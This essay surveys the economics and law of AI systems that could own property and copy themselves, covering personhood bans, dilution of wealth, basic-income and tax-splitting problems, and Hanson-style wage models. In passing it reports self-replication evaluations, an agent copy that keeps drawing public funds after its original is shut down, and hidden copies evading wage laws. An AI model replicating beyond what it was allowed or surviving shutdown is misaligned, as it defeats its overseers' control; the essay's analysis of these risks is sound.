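# AI Property Owners That Can Copy Themselves: Wealth, Contracts, Inheritance and Human Ownership

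## What a copyable owner is, and where things stand today

A copyable owner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can hold property in its own name and make copies of itself. No such owner exists today. It would differ most from a human owner in how it acquires successors. A human heir needs about two decades of care and schooling before earning a living, and inherits the parents' money but not their skills. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knew when it was copied and can work at once. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) draws this contrast for software versions of human minds. It argues that because nobody has to raise or train them, their number depends on who will pay for them and who will try to stop them.

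Nobody has observed a copyable owner, so the evidence on how one would affect an economy consists of theory, analogy and history. AI's current legal status, however, is documented.

### Owning and copying

Ownership is a legal right, so a thief who controls a stolen bicycle does not own it, and a court will order its return to the owner. Lawyers call the capacity to hold such rights legal personality or, in the United States, legal personhood. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, treats it as a bundle of abilities. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) reproduces the list: owning property, acquiring rights and owing obligations, entering contracts, and bringing or answering lawsuits in one's own name. Different legal persons can have different bundles; a company, for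 example, can own a factory but cannot marry.

The abilities to own property, make contracts and sue over wrongs depend on one another. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* points out that a contract is worthless to an AI that cannot keep the proceeds, and therefore proposes granting all three rights together.

A copyable AI would not need a mind that deserves rights for its own sake in order to own property. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, whose rights come from what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which hold rights because the arrangement is practical. A copyable owner would need only to be a juristic person. The paper traces this category to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, the traditional source of the idea that a monastery could hold certain rights as a fictitious person although it had no soul.

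The core of an AI system is a stored model, a file of numbers set during training. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that the language models behind current agents contain hundreds of billions of these numbers. The system also has a memory, a record of what it has done, promised and learned since training. A second copy of the model running without that record would have the same general skills but no information about, for example, rent the system owed. Model and memory are both data, so they cost very little to duplicate. Hardware is the expensive part, because each running copy needs its own computing power and electricity.

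Copying an AI system requires little beyond the ability to save and restart it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, describe a safety measure that reversibly suspends a system by storing its weights (the numbers in the model) and its current state. Anyone who can restart the system from this stored data can also start a second copy, given the hardware.

A *copy* is a second running instance that starts with the same abilities, aims and memories as the original and diverges from it as their experiences differ. An original and all the copies descended from it form a *lineage*. The *copying cost* is the one-off cost of making a copy, mainly the hardware, and the *running cost* is the yearly cost of keeping it working, mainly energy and upkeep. Much of the older writing concerns *emulations*, computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would;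 Hanson calls them "uploads". Conclusions from that literature apply fairly well to AI where they depend only on cheap copying, and less well where they depend on human motives.

Copying the software does not transfer or duplicate legal titles. A copy would have the password to the original's bank account, but the balance would not change, and some rule would have to settle which of the two may spend it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds a person of fifty answerable for what they did at thirty. Setting up a new legal entity is a separate step from starting a copy, though it may be just as cheap. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that the owners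 of AI entities could split one business among many such entities, with little capital in each.

### Some economics

*Capital* means durable things that help produce other things, such as a bakery's oven, and also the shares and deeds that give someone a claim on them. The oven's owner earns income from it even when other people do the baking. The *capital share* is the part of an economy's total income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers.

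*Interest* is the price of having money now instead of later. A baker who borrows £10,000 at 5% for an oven pays £500 a year in interest. A lender who reinvests every payment at the same rate doubles the original sum in a little over 14 years.

The *marginal product* of a worker is the extra output from adding one more worker while everything else stays the same. In a kitchen with one oven, the second baker might add 80 loaves a day and the fifth only 5, because the fifth spends most of the day waiting for the oven. Under competition, pay tends towards the marginal product, because an employer who pays more loses money on the hire and one who pays much less loses the worker to a rival. Adding bakers without adding ovens therefore lowers each baker's pay.

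Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one lowers the value of the other, and *complements* if more of one raises it. In a bakery, a kneading machine is a substitute for the person who kneads and a complement to the person at the counter, who has more bread to sell. AI labour could be either a substitute for human labour or a complement to it, and wage forecasts depend heavily on which one the forecaster assumes.

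The last idea is the *Malthusian economy*, named after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who wrote about population in 1798. In such an economy, the population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. Suppose a lake yields 1,000 fish a year, however many people fish in it, and a person needs 10 fish a year to live. Fifty people get 20 fish each, so the population grows until there are 100 people with 10 fish each. If a better net then doubles the yield, the population eventually reaches 200, and each person again gets 10 fish.

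The lake is a *fixed resource*, an input that nobody can make more of at will. For AI systems, the running cost corresponds to the 10 fish.

Humans in most countries have escaped this condition, and Hanson's essay gives a reason they might stay out of it for some time. Once an economy grows faster than people can have babies, wealth per head has to rise. This protection depends on humans reproducing slowly, so it doesn't extend to a population that factories can enlarge.

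### The law in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already spend money. Consumer agents shop and pay through accounts their users connect, so the money remains the user's. Some agents manage whole businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent named Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices and hires its employees, but cannot own the stock or the takings.

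American law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that the law has yet to settle whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else. In practice, according to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, and the companies' leaders decide what happens to them. A company that starts a thousand more instances of its model keeps all the revenue they earn.

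Ownership is harder to settle when one agent creates another. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers the economist Tyler Cowen's question of who owns an agent that another agent created without any human instruction. Cowen answers that nobody does, which would let the agent's earnings escape tax. Fagan would apply much older rules. If the new agent can be traced to an owner, it belongs to that owner under the doctrine of accession, just as a calf belongs to the farmer who owns the cow. If it can't be traced, it generally goes to the first party to take control of it, and the state could pay a bounty if nobody thinks the agent is worth claiming. Under both Fagan's approach and current law, an AI that multiplies creates more property.

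Four American states have gone further and written the exclusion into statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Supporters of the Idaho law worried mainly about rights for nature and animals, and AI was included alongside them. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) similarly forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals, among other things. Its definition of legal personhood matters more for property, because it covers the rights and obligations of an individual and also those of "a person other than an individual". Utah's ban therefore denies an AI the kind of legal standing a company has, as well as the kind a human has.

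Tennessee's law covers fewer kinds of things but applies more widely. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code. Legislators introduced it in February 2025, and it became a public act in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025).

AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Ohio's is the most explicit about ownership. It would bar AI systems from several things, including owning property, holding a leadership position in a business and bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It was still in committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page. The Missouri House's *HB 2286* repeats Utah's list almost word for word. Oklahoma's lower house passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's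 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That bill seems to have stalled afterward, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law on technology in schools as one of the state's few AI measures of the year. The newest proposal, reported in September, is a Kentucky bill that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

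These statutes have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood case by case. The statutes do not address whether an AI may run a corporation that is itself a legal person. Delaware has a draft bill, which nobody had introduced by mid-November, for a company managed by an AI agent. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that such a company could hold and sell property in its own name.

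English law reaches the same result without a special statute. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that an expert statement on liability for harm from AI starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. The Law Commission doubts that any present system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes it as expecting the option to receive more attention if the technology moves quickly.

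The other half of the definition, the ability to copy, is closer to existing practice, since developers routinely run many instances of one model. In published evaluations of whether models can replicate without human help, leading systems complete many of the necessary steps, and in some controlled tests all of them. Success rates have risen quickly. These tests do not establish that a model could keep its copies running and paid for in the open economy.

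### Where the question came from

Hanson argued in a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* that copying would lower wages while total wealth rose. Bostrom and Shulman, in a paper first drafted in 2020, observed that one-person-one-vote and a universal basic income both face problems once reproduction is fast and cheap. The economist Anton Korinek and several co-authors have built formal models of how income divides when machines can do human work.

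Hadfield and Koh describe a related model by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish machines that multiply faster than they should from the rest, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. AI in this model is a factor of production and owns nothing, so the danger does not depend on giving AI property rights.

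Since 2024 the debate has turned to whether AI should have economic rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that such rights would make humans safer, because an AI that can trade and keep the proceeds has more to gain from peace than from conflict. Hoel and Aguirre reply that giving AI almost any right starts a slide towards human disempowerment. AI Frontiers opposes the blanket bans on AI personhood but counts easy copying among its real dangers, because a single company could create very large numbers of legal persons.

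## What copying does to a fortune: what is divided and what is multiplied

When an AI owner copies itself, its money, land and shares have to be divided among more owners, but its skills and knowledge double because the copy has them too. Anything that a government or bank grants per person, such as a tax allowance or a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), also doubles if the copy counts as a person. This accounting rests on arithmetic and theory because no lineage of AI copies has ever owned anything, but tax authorities have long experience with owners who split one company into many.

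Suppose an AI holds 1,000,000 dollars in shares that return 5% a year, and earns 60,000 dollars a year drafting contracts. It makes nine copies and divides the shares evenly. The extra supply of contract drafters pushes pay down to 20,000 dollars. Before any copying costs, the accounts look like this:

| Dollars | Before copying | Each of the ten | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
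| Yearly return on shares | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly pay | 60,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Basic income of 1,000 a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

### Money, land and shares

If an AI with 1,000,000 dollars makes nine copies and splits the money equally among all ten, each holds 100,000 dollars. This is dilution. The lineage as a whole is no richer, and copying costs make it slightly poorer. If each new copy needs 10,000 dollars of hardware, the lineage has 910,000 dollars left to divide, or 91,000 each, plus nine machines that will wear out.

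An even split is only one option. Hanson assumes for simplicity that the original keeps its unique possessions, such as a painting or a job, and that the copy starts with nothing. The copy might also start in debt for its own hardware. These choices affect which members of the lineage are rich, but they don't change the lineage's total wealth.

Copying alone therefore cannot raise a lineage's share of existing capital. If all the capital in an economy is worth $100 million, this lineage owns 1% of it before copying and at most 1% afterward. To own more, its members have to earn, save and buy assets that someone else is willing to sell. Hanson expects lineages that copy wildly, just because they like having copies, to outnumber the others for a while and then fall behind in both wealth and numbers.

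### Skill

Each copy can draft contracts on its first day. In the example, annual pay per worker falls from 60,000 dollars to 20,000, but ten workers together earn 200,000. If each copy costs 5,000 dollars a year to run, the lineage's surplus from work rises from 55,000 dollars to 150,000. The gain would disappear if pay fell to 10,500 dollars per worker. How far pay falls in practice depends on how many other owners are also copying themselves.

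A lineage could try to protect the price of its labor by limiting how many copies it makes. Hanson suggests that some lineages would set the number centrally, so that no single copy could decide to make more. They could then charge more for each worker than it costs to run one more, and so recover their training costs, as software companies do.

Even a freely copied skill needs hardware to run on. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated sixteen route-planning programs and one exact copy of each. The 32 planners had 64 tasks but only four computing slots, so copying doubled the number of planners without doubling how many could work at once. In a market like that, the owner of the slots could take much of the gain from copying.

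The simulation also illustrates how much depends on the legal treatment of a copy. It ran under three sets of rules:

- The copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay.
- The original licensed out the skill and collected the pay, while temporary workers with no accounts did the tasks.
- The copy was a successor that took on the original's standing commitments but not its bank balance, and was paid for the tasks it performed.

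The planners did the same work in the same way each time. The economy had 24 participants under the licensing rule, counting the eight customers, and 40 under the other two. The experiment shows only that all three arrangements are coherent enough to run. It does not test which would work well among owners who could gain from cheating.

### Stealing and selling a skill

A skill stored in software is valuable property that is easy to lose, because a thief who takes one copy's files gets the skill of all ten. The lineage can still draft contracts, but now the thief can run thousands of rival drafters. If that pushes pay down to the running cost of 5,000 dollars, the lineage loses its surplus of 150,000 dollars a year. At 5% interest, a lasting income of that size was worth 3,000,000 dollars, three times as much as all ten copies' shares. Stealing one copy's shares would take only 100,000 dollars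 and leave the other nine copies untouched, and a court could order the shares returned. A court could also order the thief to delete stolen files, but it could not be sure that no other copy existed.

Bostrom and Shulman extend the point to countries, since a country's wealth might consist largely of such software and be vulnerable to a single act of piracy. They also note that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. Hanson describes how one stolen emulation could be copied into millions of slaves kept in hidden places. He expects emulations to take elaborate precautions, such as living in physical bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

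A sale can do as much damage as a theft, because each copy can sell the whole skill. One copy's share of the surplus is 15,000 dollars a year, worth 300,000 dollars at 5% interest. If a rival offers 500,000 dollars for the files, that copy gains by accepting, but the other nine stand to lose 2,700,000 dollars in total. A copy that suspects another of planning to sell also has a reason to sell first, even at a lower price. Copies that still cared about one another's income might refuse to sell, but copies diverge over time, and the rival can buy the skill from any one of them that is willing.

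Investors who foresaw such a sale would hesitate to pay for training. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that the law might have to restrict an individual instance's right to sell the valuable software it embodies. If their idea of shared rights for related instances were applied to this software, the other nine instances could block the sale.

Under either rule, a copyable owner would not fully own itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should legally own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. The proposal leaves open how to tell copyable agents apart, so it does not settle what ownership means when ten agents have identical weights.

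### Claims per head

Dividing a fortune among an AI's copies costs people outside the lineage nothing, but duplicating its entitlements does impose a cost on them. Suppose the AI kept its 1,000,000 dollars in a bank instead of in shares, and a public scheme insured the first 250,000 dollars of each customer's deposits. A single owner would have 750,000 dollars at risk if the bank failed. Ten copies with 100,000 dollars each would have nothing at risk. The lineage would have no more money than before, but the scheme would insure another 750,000 dollars, and whoever funds it would bear that risk.

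Any rule of this kind needs a way to count AIs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They propose a registered company, run by AIs and owned by humans, that holds the property in its own name. A new copy would then add a worker to the company without adding a legal person. This helps only if creating another company is harder than copying an AI, which may not be the case.

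Some copies might also make claims they have no right to make. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers a government department whose AI agent spreads to other machines. An unregistered copy could lodge claims or draw public funds in the department's name, even after the department had shut down the original.

Voting raises the same difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would favor whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

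### The basic-income argument

Shulman and Bostrom make the best-known argument about per-head claims in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They start from a common proposal, a tax-funded basic income for when AI has put many people out of work, and suppose that digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. If those minds multiply quickly, the government either runs out of money or has to cut the payment for everyone.

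Suppose a fund pays out 8 trillion dollars a year in equal shares. Among 8 billion people, each share is 1,000 dollars. If 72 billion copies join, there are 80 billion recipients and each share falls to 100 dollars. If a person needs 500 dollars a year to survive, the share becomes too small as soon as the copies outnumber the humans. A population of one million copies that doubled every month would reach that point in 13 months, if factories could supply the hardware.

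The payment itself could finance growth in the number of claimants, because an owner with no other income can afford to run another copy as long as the payment exceeds that copy's running cost. As in a Malthusian economy, the number of claimants then rises until the payment only just covers the running cost. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect an equal payment to fall below human subsistence, towards that of a digital mind.

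Working copies would also pay tax, which would slow the decline. If each of the 72 billion copies paid 60 dollars a year, the fund would grow to 12.3 trillion dollars and the payment would be 154 dollars instead of 100. To keep the payment at 1,000 dollars, each copy would have to pay in as much as it drew out. That is unlikely if competition among copies has pushed their wages down close to their running costs.

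The government could abandon equal payments and send each dollar where it does the most good. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this would favor minds that are cheap to run. They suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a month of human life would cost as much as 120 months of digital life. If a month of life is worth about the same to a human and a digital mind, an official who wants the most benefit per dollar will fund the digital minds first.

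*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that fair treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more support, and few people consider this discrimination against everyone else. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans more than copies because humans cost more to keep alive.

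This is a good objection to the argument that fairness would force the payment below human subsistence, but the number of claimants would still grow. If all costs follow the 120-to-1 ratio, a copy needs a little over 4 dollars a year. Paying everyone just enough to live on would cost 4 trillion dollars for the humans and 0.3 trillion for the 72 billion copies, well within the budget. But the money would run out at 960 billion copies, and a population of 72 billion that doubled every month would reach that number in less than four months.

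The post also questions whether digital minds would be cheaper to sustain than humans, since Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence beyond the falling price of computer hardware. If a copy cost more to run than a human costs to feed, the payment would stop covering a copy's running costs before it stopped covering a human's food, and copying to collect the payment would end before it threatened anyone's survival.

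The argument also depends on copies being entitled to the payment, which does not follow from their owning property, since companies own property and receive no basic income. It is also unclear how many claimants there would be. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) predicts that people will create relatively few AI systems that pursue their own goals without supervision, but adds that their numbers could become very large if nobody regulated their reproduction. If copies qualified and multiplied, a government would have to favor humans openly, limit copying or count claimants in some other way.

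### How tax law treats owners who split

Governments have used a different count for decades, because business owners can also multiply by setting up several companies. According to ACCA's *Associated companies and corporation tax*, a company in the United Kingdom pays 19% tax if its profits are 50,000 pounds or less and 25% if they exceed 250,000 pounds, with the rate rising gradually in between. A company with profits of 250,000 pounds owes 62,500 pounds. If its owner could split it into five companies with profits of 50,000 pounds each, they would all pay the lower rate and owe 47,500 pounds in total, a saving of 15,000 pounds.

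The British rule removes the saving by dividing the profit limits among all the companies under common control. HMRC's *CTM03935*, a page in the tax authority's internal manual, gives the example of a company with three associated companies. Its limits fall to 12,500 and 62,500 pounds, a quarter of their normal size. With five companies the upper limit is 50,000 pounds, so each pays 25% and the owner gains nothing by splitting.

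The United States once allowed each company an exemption from a surtax, an additional tax on profits above a certain level. In *Bobsee Corporation v. United States*, four separately incorporated citrus groves sued over their exemptions, seeking a refund of taxes for 1961. One of the main questions was whether the authorities could refuse the exemptions because of the principal purpose of creating the companies. Such a test requires a court to examine motives case by case.

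Congress later adopted a rule that did not depend on motive. The Joint Committee's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970) describes how the act phased out multiple exemptions over six years, leaving each group of commonly controlled companies with a single exemption of 25,000 dollars. The Internal Revenue Code still applies this kind of limit to a credit that protects retained profits from a penalty tax. A controlled group gets one amount of 250,000 dollars, which its members normally share equally.

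A similar rule for lineages would change the basic-income example. If the 72 billion copies belonged to one million lineages and each lineage received one payment, humans would still get almost 1,000 dollars each, while each copy would get about one cent. An owner could no longer collect more payments by copying itself, but copies without work would have almost nothing to live on, which is a serious objection if they can suffer.

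The existing tax rules would not cover most lineages. ACCA explains that two companies are associated if one controls the other or if the same company or people control both. Ten copies that own their property separately may have no more control over one another than adult siblings do, even if they began with identical aims. A rule for lineages would have to associate copies by their common descent.

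It would also need an accurate count of copies. *Companies may have claimed the wrong amount of marginal relief* (Wellway, an accountancy firm, 2025) reports that HMRC has been contacting companies it suspects of leaving associated companies out of their tax returns. Companies appear on a public register, whereas an AI system could start a copy on rented hardware in another country without telling anyone.

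## When an owner would copy itself, and how far wages would fall

An owner that wants to make money will copy itself whenever a copy would earn more than it costs to build and run. Each copy adds a worker to its trade, which lowers pay there, and copying continues until a new copy only just covers its costs. Hanson made this argument about emulations in 1994 and refined it over the next two decades. The argument is theoretical, because nobody has seen a labor market in which workers can copy themselves.

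### The contract lawyer

Hanson begins with an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson assumes for simplicity that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. Suppose she thinks that 10,000 dollars a year, enough to pay for energy and upkeep, makes a life worth living. Contract lawyers earn 50,000, so she agrees to be copied.

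Hanson then supposes that the copy receives no gift and instead borrows the price of its own hardware. If its pay covers the repayments and leaves 10,000 dollars, it is still glad to exist, and the lawyer agrees to this arrangement too. The loan could come from her or from an outside investor, who might take a share of the copy's earnings instead of a fixed payment. The number of lawyers can then grow without depending on anyone's generosity.

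After the first copy, she and the copy each decide again whether to copy themselves, at a slightly lower wage. They stop copying when the wage no longer covers the repayments and the 10,000 dollars. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are copies of her, and many of the previous lawyers have lost their work.

One willing lawyer can have this effect only because she can copy herself. Suppose a city needs 1,000 lawyers, and two people would do the job for very little. If they are ordinary humans, they fill two posts, and employers have to pay enough to attract even the most reluctant of the other 998 lawyers they need. If the two can copy themselves, they can fill all 1,000 posts, and employers need to pay only what those two will accept. The other 998 may think it degrading to copy oneself for low pay, but refusing would lose them the work without raising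 the wage.

Hanson adds the condition that the willing lineages must be too numerous to conspire to keep wages high. Suppose customers spend 50 million dollars a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, human lawyers leave the trade when pay drops below 30,000 dollars, and a copy costs 12,000 a year in total. A lineage with no rivals could stop at about 1,670 copies, hold the wage just under 30,000, and make 30 million dollars a year. At 4,170 copies, the wage would be 12,000 and the lineage would make nothing. A rival lineage has a reason to add more copies, because each one earns it almost 18,000 dollars a year, while most of the loss from the lower wage falls on the first lineage. Two lineages could still agree to limit their copies, but each would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

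### The break-even wage

For a copy that is meant to last, the break-even wage is the yearly running cost plus the interest rate times the copying cost. In that example, energy and upkeep cost 10,000 dollars a year, the hardware costs 20,000 and the interest rate is 10%, so the break-even wage is 10,000 + 0.10 × 20,000, or 12,000 dollars a year. An owner who pays cash for the hardware has the same costs, because it gives up the 2,000 dollars a year that the money would have earned elsewhere.

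Renting hardware leads to the same result if hardware owners compete. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes subsistence for an emulation as the least it can pay a cloud computing company for enough hardware to run on. In the example, that would be 1,000 dollars a month, or 12,000 a year. A lineage that also wants each copy to have 5,000 dollars a year to spend on itself would stop copying when wages fell to 17,000 a year, and lineages that want less would take over the trade below that wage.

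At a wage of 50,000 dollars, the first copies are extremely profitable. A copy has 40,000 a year left after its running costs, so it can pay for its hardware in six months. After interest, the profit is 38,000 a year. Who receives it depends on which party is hard to replace:

- If many lenders compete, they get their 2,000 dollars of interest and the copy keeps the 38,000.
- If only one lender will deal with a newly made copy, it can demand almost the whole 40,000 and leave the copy with its running cost.
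- The original can set terms before the copy exists, for instance that the copy will pay it 38,000 dollars a year. It might be kinder than that, since it is about to become both parties.
- If factories cannot keep up with orders, the hardware makers can raise their prices. A buyer who expected the wage to stay at 50,000 would pay up to 400,000 dollars for a machine that costs 20,000 to make.

These profits disappear when the wage falls to 12,000 dollars. The buyers of legal work then gain instead, because their 50 million dollars pays for 4,170 lawyers rather than 1,000.

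The original's pay has also fallen by 38,000 dollars a year. If ten copies each paid it 38,000 dollars for one year, that would make up for ten years of the loss. An owner who would prefer that nobody copied still has a reason to copy early, because it can't stop others from pushing the wage down and the profits go to whoever copies first.

### Cheaper hardware and shared training

The formula assumes that hardware keeps its price, but computers have been getting cheaper for decades. Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* includes falling hardware prices in a standard model of economic growth, where total labor is human labor plus the labor of machines that can fully replace it. Leaving aside wear and running costs, a machine's wage in the model equals the price of its hardware times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which that price is falling. The two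 rates are added because anyone who buys a machine loses both the interest on the money and part of the machine's resale value.

Suppose the price of the 20,000-dollar machine halves every two years. After one year it is worth about 14,100 dollars, so the buyer has lost 5,900 in value, plus 2,000 in interest. With the running cost of 10,000, the break-even wage is about 17,900 dollars instead of 12,000. Falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, which keeps wages up for a while. But for a machine bought two years later, the break-even wage is about 13,900 dollars, and after ten years it is about 10,200, nearly all of it running cost.

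Hanson also points out that the people who pay for a machine have to get their money back from its wages, either by owning the machine or by lending to a machine that owns itself. The wage is the same in both cases. Wages would therefore fall whether or not AI systems had property rights, but those rights would change who collects the profit as wages fall.

Copies can share the cost of training. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson expects the wage in each type of job to equal the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to bring a second competitor into that job. If training one lawyer costs a million dollars and the training never goes out of date, the interest at 10 percent is 100,000 dollars a year. That is 24 dollars for each of 4,170 copies. In a specialty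 that needs only five lawyers, it is 20,000 dollars each, which raises the break-even wage from 12,000 dollars to 32,000.

Once a rare talent can be copied, it is no longer rare and stops earning a premium. In a passage from his book on emulations, reproduced on the economics website Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers will no longer cost much more than janitors.

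The book, *The Age of Em* (2016), is less exact about the final wage than the word "subsistence" suggests. It predicts that once 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. In the running example, that would allow any wage up to 48,000 dollars, only slightly below the starting wage. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) asks whether Hanson means 50% above subsistence or 1%. An unsigned reply under the review, apparently from Hanson, guesses that 10% is typical, which would be 13,200 dollars. A copy earning that much would have 1,200 dollars a year to save or spend, compared with 36,000 for a copy earning 48,000. The prospects of a copyable owner that lives by its work therefore depend heavily on how far above subsistence wages would settle,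 which nobody has established.

### Capital, land and human subsistence

The price of a copy sets the wage at which copying stops. How many copies it takes to reach that wage depends on the rest of the economy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, examines this with a common formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labor and to capital. The wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, adding labor without adding capital or improving technology lowers the wage.

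If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and AI makes the labor force ten times larger while capital stays the same, the wage falls by about 60%, from $50,000 to about $19,900. Barnett thinks a fall of this kind is plausible because computing hardware is easier to expand than most other capital. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project.

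But if capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to 50,000 dollars. Copying therefore lowers wages only to the extent that something else grows more slowly than labor, and investors have a strong reason to build whatever is scarce. Suppose capital in the example earns 10% at the start. By the time the labor force has grown about twelvefold, capital is so scarce that it earns 44%. The wage is then about 18,700 dollars, which leaves a copy 8,700 after running costs, also 44% of the price of its hardware. Investors now have no reason to prefer copies to factories, so both grow together and the wage stops falling. The break-even formula still holds, but with an interest rate of 44% instead of 10%. *AGI Scenarios*, a model of gradual automation, has a similar turning point, after which labor is no longer scarce and the wage drops to what capital earns.

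Wages fall further than this only if some resource is fixed. Barnett adds land to the formula with an exponent c, and the three exponents sum to 1. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the wage falls by about 21% each time labor and capital both grow tenfold. A 26% improvement in technology over the same period would offset the loss. Barnett expects technology to offset it for many years, because AI systems can do research in addition to other work, and human wages might even rise.

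Barnett expects that in the long run technological progress will fail to keep up with the growth of the AI population, because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the growing population of AI systems will bid up the price of land and energy.

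If AI systems can do every job, the floor under wages becomes the cost of running an AI instead of the cost of keeping a person alive. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The formula supports the prediction that wages would fall, but these probabilities are not calculated from it.

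Barnett accepts the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, but points out that their wages might still not buy enough food. Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides gain from trade when humans do the tasks in which they are least far behind, even if AI is better at every task.

A better objection is that the formula treats an hour of human work as the same as an hour of AI work. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that if the two differ even somewhat, human wages can be high in an economy that could run without human workers, although they would be a small share of total income. In Hanson's 2001 model, human wages also rise with the economy if people spend a constant share of their income on service by real humans because of the status it confers. These differences between human and AI work protect human wages, but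 they don't protect copyable owners, whose copies are perfect substitutes for them.

### What slows the fall

The number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make hardware. Hanson expects this to be very fast. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he says that an economy that could manufacture its workers might double every month or even every week. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, finds this absurd. His review on Econlib points to zoning, natural resources and many other bottlenecks, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, both of which brought huge jumps in growth. Caplan answers that the bottlenecks would keep accelerating along with the economy.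 For wages, the dispute is mainly about timing. If factories were slow, early copies and hardware makers would earn high profits for longer, but wages would still fall as the hardware arrived.

New workers also take time to learn. Hanson notes in his 1994 essay that a fast emulation could learn a profession's books quickly, but that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be humans working at human speed. Wages in a profession with no trained emulations would stay high longer than in contract law. They would still be at risk, because a copy could borrow money to learn the trade whenever the wage was high enough to repay the loan.

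Customers may not want a thousand identical workers. Hanson expects large families of copies to do worse in trades that reward creativity, because the members think alike. The similarity might help in contract law, since a customer who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the rest.

Technology can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. In Hanson's growth model, each job makes the others more valuable, so while computers do only a few jobs, they raise the pay of the humans who do the rest. Wages fall once computers do most jobs. Computers could take over those jobs quickly. In one version of the model, humans' advantage over computers is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, and computer prices halve every two years. If output per person also grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in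 four years.

Finally, lineages could limit their own numbers. *The Age of Em* assumes that they have not organized to avoid competing, and the example of the 1,670 lawyers suggests how much money depends on that assumption. A government could keep wages up by law, but Hanson warns in the Gizmodo interview that businesses would then run hidden copies, and that stopping this might take draconian enforcement.

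### Which lineages grow

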